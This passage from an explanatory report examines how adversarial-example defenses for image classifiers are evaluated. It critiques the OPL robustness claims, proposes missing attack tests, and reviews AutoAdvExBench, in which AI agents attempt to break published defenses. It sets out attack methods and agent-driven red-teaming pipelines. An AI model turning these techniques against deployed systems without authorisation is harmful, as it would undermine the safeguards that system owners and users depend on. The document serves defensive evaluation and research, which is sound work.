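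A defense's survival over time is evidence that it works only if people have tried to break it. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues estimated that only one paper re-evaluated existing defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. A defense that nobody has tested in the five years since its publication has no more support than it had when it was published. Adversarial training has much better support, because researchers have attacked it since 2017 and lowered its robustness scores only slightly.

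The order of the last two rows depends on the claim. A proof is the stronger evidence for a claim about a stated budget. Field results are the most direct evidence that a deployed system is safer, although a year without a successful attack may only mean that nobody tried one.

### A current claim: Oscillatory Predictive Learning

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, September 2026) reported 76.63% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 for a method called Oscillatory Predictive Learning (OPL), compared with 73.71% for the leading adversarially trained convolutional network. On CIFAR-100, OPL reached a reported 50.44%, compared with 44.07% for the best adversarially trained network described earlier. OPL uses no adversarial training or purification, and its training took about 1/358 of the computation used to train the leading CIFAR-10 network. OPL would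 be a large advance if these figures hold.

OPL builds on a network design called AKOrN, which Miyato, Löwe and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Kuramoto Oscillatory Neurons*, introduced. An ordinary artificial neuron outputs a single number. An AKOrN neuron, or oscillator, instead holds a direction, stored as N numbers with a total length of 1. With N = 2, it resembles the hand of a clock. The design borrows from the Kuramoto model, which describes how connected oscillators fall into step. In that model, the angle θᵢ of oscillator i changes at the rate

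ωᵢ + Σⱼ Jᵢⱼ · sin(θⱼ − θᵢ)

where ωᵢ is its own speed of rotation and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of its connection to oscillator j. Take two oscillators 60° apart, with J = 1 and no rotation of their own. In a step of 0.1 time units, each turns about 5° towards the other, which narrows the gap to 50°. With J = −1, they turn apart.

In the network, each oscillator x follows a more general rule:

Δx = Ωx + Proj(c + Σⱼ Jⱼxⱼ), then x ← (x + γΔx)/‖x + γΔx‖

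The matrix Ω makes the oscillator rotate, and c is a push that depends on the image. The weights J form a convolutional filter, so nearby oscillators pull on one another. Proj keeps only the part of the push that turns the oscillator, γ is the step size, and the division restores the oscillator's length to 1. After its updates, the layer combines groups of oscillators and passes on the lengths of the results, which depend on how well the oscillators line up. OPL has three such layers with three updates each. It is a randomized defense by default because its oscillators start in random directions.

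The hope is that if an attacker disturbs a few oscillators, their neighbours will bring them back into alignment. OPL adds a training stage before the usual training on labelled images. In this stage, the network learns without labels to predict its internal description of one altered view of a picture from another.

Miyato and colleagues reported 58.91% robust accuracy for a convolutional AKOrN with N = 2, and 51.56% for a version with the same N that uses attention in its last layer. The attention version had no robust accuracy when N = 4. In a separate test with N = 2, removing Proj from the update rule reduced robust accuracy from 64.9% to 0.1%.

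### What the OPL tests show

Habibi and colleagues ran more than the standard suite. The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10, and a dash means they reported no result.

| Test | AKOrN alone | OPL |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 84.99% | 86.81% |
| AutoAttack for randomized defenses, 8/255, 20 draws | 64.98% | 76.63% |
| PGD, 8/255, 10 steps | – | 79.80% |
| PGD, 8/255, 50 steps | – | 76.51% |
| PGD, 8/255, 100 steps | – | 76.10% |
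| Square Attack, 8/255 | – | 81.81% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50, 8/255 | 67.05% | 70.59% |
| PGD, ℓ2 budget 0.5, 100 steps | – | 82.11% |
| Transfer from a ResNet-50, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 76.32% | 78.52% |
| Natural corruptions such as blur and fog | 80.69% | 82.61% |

OPL fails the white-box check. Under ℓ∞, adversarial examples built on a ResNet-50, without using OPL's weights, lowered OPL's accuracy to 70.59%, six points below its accuracy under white-box AutoAttack. The ℓ2 attack built without OPL's weights also lowered accuracy more than the white-box attack did. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge the ℓ∞ result and say that stronger adaptive attacks might lower accuracy further.

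The defensible figure is therefore at most 70.59%, below the 73.71% of the leading adversarially trained network. Chance is unlikely to explain the six-point difference between 76.63% and 70.59%. Habibi and colleagues don't state how many images they attacked, but a difference that large would exceed the 95% margin of error with only about 400 images, even if the two attacks used different images. The "±0.76" they attach to 76.63% is the spread between five trained networks, not the sampling error.

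AKOrN alone passes the same check, since the white-box attack is two points stronger than the transfer attack. The problem therefore arises when the training stage is added. That stage seems to improve the result by 11.65 points under AutoAttack but only 3.54 under the transfer attack. Some of the larger gain probably comes from making OPL harder to attack through its gradients, as happened with the A3 module under PGD.

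There is also evidence in OPL's favour. Its accuracy improved under all 15 types of natural corruption tested. The randomness doesn't seem to explain its score, because a version with fixed starting directions and slightly different training settings scored 76.81%. The comparison with diffusion purification is limited, because DiffPure's original score depended on inaccurate gradients, while OPL has just nine updates and a program can compute exact gradients through them.

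Habibi and colleagues use DiffPure as a benchmark and claim to beat its score of 71.29% by 5.34 points under the same version of AutoAttack. Attacks with better gradients have since reduced DiffPure's score to between 42% and 47%. Carlini and colleagues recommend comparing a new defense with the lowest known score for an old one. The fall in DiffPure's score is also a reason not to rely on this version of AutoAttack alone.

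Habibi and colleagues provide training and evaluation scripts for OPL but do not mention trained weights, so an outsider may have to retrain it and might get a quite different network. Two runs with identical listed settings had robust accuracies of 75.85% and 30.13%, so either the method is unstable or the paper omits a setting that matters. The paper also gives the length of the label-free training as 400 epochs in some places and 700 in another.

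### Which OPL tests are missing

No independent attack on OPL seems to have appeared by early October 2026, which is unsurprising so soon after publication. Several tests would be useful even before anyone designs a new attack:

- Raise the budget until accuracy reaches zero. Habibi and colleagues report only one budget in each norm.
- Run the full standard AutoAttack on the version with fixed starting directions. The suite for randomized defenses, as they used it, contains only two untargeted forms of Auto-PGD and leaves out the targeted attack that has been the most dependable.
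- Increase the random draws and restarts. They varied only the number of PGD steps, and accuracy was still falling slightly at 100.
- Estimate gradients by averaging over many small changes to the image, as the attack on k-winners-take-all did.
- Plant adversarial examples and check whether the attacks find them.
- Report the number of images and the worst result for each one over all attacks, including the transfer attack.

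A transfer attack from a more closely related network would be especially informative. When Habibi and colleagues changed N from 2 to 4, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% and robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They conjecture that oscillators with N = 2 are too tightly coupled for an attacker to push them separately. But Miyato and colleagues had observed that oscillators with N = 2 fluctuate noisily from one update to the next, which could also make gradients less useful to an attacker. A tester could build adversarial examples on the N = 4 network and try them on the N = 2 network. If most of them work, the N = 2 network is mainly making adversarial examples hard to find, not eliminating them. If few work, Habibi and colleagues' explanation becomes more plausible, though the two networks might be vulnerable to different changes to the input.

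## Who should test the claim, and can AI systems do it?

The inventors of a defense should attack it first because they know it best, but the robustness figure that others rely on should come from people who gain nothing if the defense survives. Few researchers do this work, and neither public contests nor AI agents have yet made up for the shortage. In tests published in 2025, a combination of agents broke 37% of real research defenses. An agent is therefore worth running as a low-effort first check, but its failure to break a defense is only weak evidence that the defense works.

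### Why inventors stop too soon

The inventors of a defense decide when to stop testing it, and it is natural to stop when the attacks fail. If robust accuracy is low, they look for a bug or change the defense, but if it is high, they have the result they hoped for. Suppose ten of 100 first evaluations contain an error that makes the defense look too weak, and another ten contain one that makes it look too strong. If the inventors investigate every disappointing result and none of the others, they correct the first ten errors and publish the other ten. The published errors then all make the defenses look too strong, even though nobody was dishonest.

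Inventors also tend to overlook weaknesses in their own defenses. They would have tried to fix any weakness they thought of during design, so the attacks they think of later tend to be ones the defense can handle.

Reviewers are badly placed to correct either problem. People can find errors like the faulty line in Sabre's evaluation code only by reading or running the program. A reviewer with several papers to judge is unlikely to do this, especially since much of the code is hard to run.

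### Why outsiders seldom step in

Carlini and colleagues observe that academics seldom count breaking a single defense as a contribution, so an outsider who does it usually gets less credit than the inventors got for proposing the defense. Someone who tries hard to break a defense and fails has even less to publish.

Attackers are also biased, since they gain only if the defense breaks. This does less harm than the inventors' bias, because others can easily check a claimed break. But developers rarely hear about failed attacks, which would be a reason to trust a defense. A company or funder could fix this by paying testers the same amount whatever they find and publishing every result, along with the time and computation the testers used.

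### Public contests

Mądry and colleagues published their MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks as a challenge, inviting outsiders to attack them. Years of attempts have barely lowered the CIFAR-10 network's robust accuracy. But outsiders focused on these two networks and did not closely test most newer defenses.

*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), written by a team mostly from Google, proposed something more ambitious, a contest with a large prize pool and no perturbation budget. Defenders would submit a classifier that tells birds from bicycles. It could decline to answer on some pictures, but had to answer correctly on most ordinary ones and never be confidently wrong. Attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle.

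Google Research's *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge*, from September 2018, used human judges instead of a perturbation budget. A defense would count as broken if it confidently labelled as "bird" any submitted picture that all the human labellers had called a bicycle. This test is much closer to what a real attacker can do than a perturbation limit of 8/255, and much harder to withstand. If a classifier is confidently wrong on one picture in 10,000, an attacker who submits 10,000 random pictures has a 63% chance of breaking it.

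The contest was to begin once someone had conclusively solved a warm-up with fixed attacks. According to the project's web page, Google's *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, an ordinary ResNet trained for the task had an accuracy of 98.8% on unaltered pictures and 2.5% under the most damaging warm-up attack. In both cases, the network could skip a fifth of the pictures. In May 2024, more than five years after the announcement, the page still described the warm-up as underway and the contest as yet to start.

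The main contest apparently never took place, though Google does not seem to have formally ended it. It therefore provides no evidence for or against any defense, and shows only that offering a prize doesn't guarantee a test.

Even a completed contest would be hard to interpret unless we knew how many people had seriously tried to break the defense. If each competent attacker has a 30% chance of breaking a weak defense, one attacker misses the weakness 70% of the time, but ten working independently all miss it only about 3% of the time. Organisers should therefore publish the number of attackers and their effort as well as the best attack.

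### How AutoAdvExBench tests AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that can read files, write and run programs, and use the results to decide what to do next. Agents don't work for credit or publications, so they might take on the routine attacks that researchers skip. Carlini and colleagues built AutoAdvExBench in March 2025 to measure how well agents can carry out these attacks.

The team started from almost all of the 612,495 papers uploaded to a large preprint server over ten years. A simple statistical classifier reduced these to just over 10,000, and the language model GPT-4o picked out the 1,652 possible defense papers. The team then selected the 211 by hand. They included only a few of the dozens of variants of adversarial training, because an attack that works on one should work on the others. The 46 papers whose code they could run yielded 51 implementations, since some papers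 propose several defenses and some defenses exist in more than one version.

The team added 24 teaching versions of real defenses, rewritten as short, clear programs for a Google self-study course published in 2020. By comparing the two groups, the team could see how much of an agent's difficulty came from untidy research code and how much from the defenses.

For each defense, an agent could use the source code, a working version of the defended classifier and 1,000 images. It had to return 1,000 altered images, with changes no larger than 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet and 0.3 for MNIST. It could make unlimited attempts. Giving agents the paper that described the defense did not help and sometimes made them do worse.

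The benchmark counts an attack as successful if it pushes robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy. A perfect score is practically impossible under this rule because some of the 51 implementations use genuine adversarial training. For example, an agent lowered the accuracy of a TRADES network from 85.4% to 57.2%, close to the 53.08% that AutoAttack measured for the main TRADES network. The attack still counts as a failure because accuracy had to fall below 42.7%.

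### What the agents achieved

When the team gave three language models only the code and the paper and asked for an attack, none of them broke a defense in eight attempts. Existing general-purpose coding agents broke none either. The team then designed an agent that works through four steps, as a human attacker would. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the best model on real code in March 2025, and the table shows how many of the 51 real implementations it got through each step.

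| Step | Implementations completed |
|---|---|
| Run the defense on an image and obtain class probabilities | 31 |
| Make the whole defense differentiable | 22 |
| Carry out a working single-step attack (FGSM) | 13 |
| Extend it to a working multi-step attack (PGD) | 11 |

The published version, from July 2025, added newer models. In it, Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the real implementations, more than twice Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share.

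| Agent | Version of the paper | Teaching versions broken | Real implementations broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | March 2025 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | March 2025 | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | July 2025 | 79% | 30% |
| Several agents combined | July 2025 | 87% | 37% |

The 13% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet is approximate, since the March version also gives counts of six and nine out of 51 for the same model. With any of these figures, the gap between teaching code and real code is large. In the March results, one model did best on the teaching versions and another did best on real code, so success on teaching exercises is a poor guide to success on a research team's own code.

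These results are for models from mid-2025 or earlier, and no scores for later models seem to have been published. The paper's online results table, Carlini's *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, still listed nothing newer than Claude 3.7 Sonnet in March 2026. Newer models would probably do better, judging by the jump from 13% to 30% between two Claude models.

Low cost is the strongest argument for using agents. In the March tests, attacking a defense cost $0.51 to $3.74 in model fees, and working through all 75 took 24 to 56 hours on a machine with one graphics processor. At the higher price, a conference could try an agent on 100 submitted defenses for under $400.

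### Why an agent's failure proves little

Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed on 40 of the 51 real implementations. In 20 of those cases, it never attempted an attack because it couldn't turn the code into a program that takes an image and returns probabilities. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written in the first version of the machine-learning library TensorFlow. They kept calling functions that did not exist in that version, so these failures reflect the age of the code rather than the robustness of the defenses.

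Even when the agents could run a defense, they often missed weaknesses that people had found. The table compares the best result by any agent in the March version with results from the independent attacks described earlier. The networks and test images may differ slightly, so only large gaps matter.

| Defense | Accuracy without attack, AutoAdvExBench | After the best agent's attack | After the attack by researchers |
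|---|---|---|---|
| k-winners-take-all | 85.0% | 2.0% | 0.16% |
| Sabre, original version | 99.8% | 3.1% | 0% |
| Error-correcting networks | 89.0% | 62.9% | under 5% |
| Ensemble everything everywhere | 85.2% | 83.7% | 4% |
| SODEF | 94.4% | 90.9% | 64.2% |
| Network with a fixed output point for each class | 94.0% | no valid attack | under 0.5% |

The agents did well against k-winners-take-all and the original Sabre, but had little success against the multi-resolution ensemble. On SODEF they did much worse than even AutoAttack, which reaches 71.28%. A tester should therefore run the standard suite as well as an agent.

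A rough calculation shows how little a developer learns from a failed agent. Suppose the developer starts out 90% sure that a new defense is much weaker than claimed, and the agent breaks 37% of such defenses. If the agent fails, the probability that the defense is weak drops only to

0.9 × 0.63 / (0.9 × 0.63 + 0.1) ≈ 85%.

If a team of experts that breaks 95% of weak defenses had failed instead, the probability that the defense is weak would have dropped to 31%. The calculation assumes that neither tester ever wrongly reports breaking a strong defense, which is reasonable if someone checks the altered images.

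### Have the models already read the answers?

Researchers had published breaks of several of the 51 defenses before the agents tried them. A model may have seen those papers or the attack code in its training data, in which case its score would partly measure memory. Carlini and colleagues are not much worried about this because the success rates were low and giving a model the published attack paper did not significantly improve its results.

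Both reasons were stronger in March 2025 than they are now. The combined agents' rate is 37%, and a more capable model might be able to use an attack paper that an earlier one could not. The benchmark may overstate how well an agent will do against a developer's new defense, because no published break exists for the model to remember. A fairer test would use only defenses published after the model's training data ends. Carlini and colleagues suggest updating the benchmark with new defenses, which would make such a test possible.

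Contamination does not make a successful attack less valid, though. If the altered images are within the budget and the network misclassifies them, the attack counts whether the agent invented the method or remembered it.

### Agents as assistants

Agents have become reliable at the simpler job of following written instructions for an attack. In *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors*, Eniolade (2026) tested this on models that predict illness or death from patient data. Each agent received a detailed procedure with pseudocode and formulas, wrote its own code for four measurements, and combined them into a security score. The measurements included an FGSM attack and a test of whether an outsider could tell which patients' records had been used in training. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, and the older GPT-4o completed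 11.

A run counts as correct if the agent's numbers match a reference solution, even if the attack is weak, as FGSM is. The study has a single author, and its scoring formula comes from another preprint by the same author that had not been peer reviewed. But the study suggests a sensible division of labour, in which an agent repairs old code and runs the mechanical checks from the previous section, while a person works out why an attack fails.

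Research on language models supports the same conclusion. *Claudini* (2026) reports that agents devised attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing ones, mostly by recombining and tuning them. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found that human experts could still succeed where automated attacks failed.

Anyone who uses an agent should recompute its results with separate code. If the agent exceeds the attack budget on a few images or evaluates the wrong network, its result is invalid, however impressive it looks. When an agent's attack fails, the planted-example test described earlier can show whether the attack was too weak for its failure to count as evidence of robustness.

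### What official documents require

Official documents do little to make up for the missing incentives. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) as NIST AI 100-2, classifies attacks on AI systems and ways to reduce the harm, and defines the terms. It is meant to give other standards and future practice guides a common language. This is useful for writing a threat model, but the document does not require developers to have anyone attack a defense.

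Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk AI systems to achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Where appropriate, they must take measures against inputs designed to make a model err, which the Article calls adversarial examples. Lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others.

The Article doesn't set a perturbation budget or minimum robust accuracy, or require an adaptive attack or an outside attacker. A developer could try to comply by running a few off-the-shelf attacks, but many defenses withstood such attacks before someone broke them. Technical standards written to support the Act could require more. In the meantime, a buyer who wants an independent adaptive attack should require it in the contract, along with the tester's access to the weights and right to publish the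 result.
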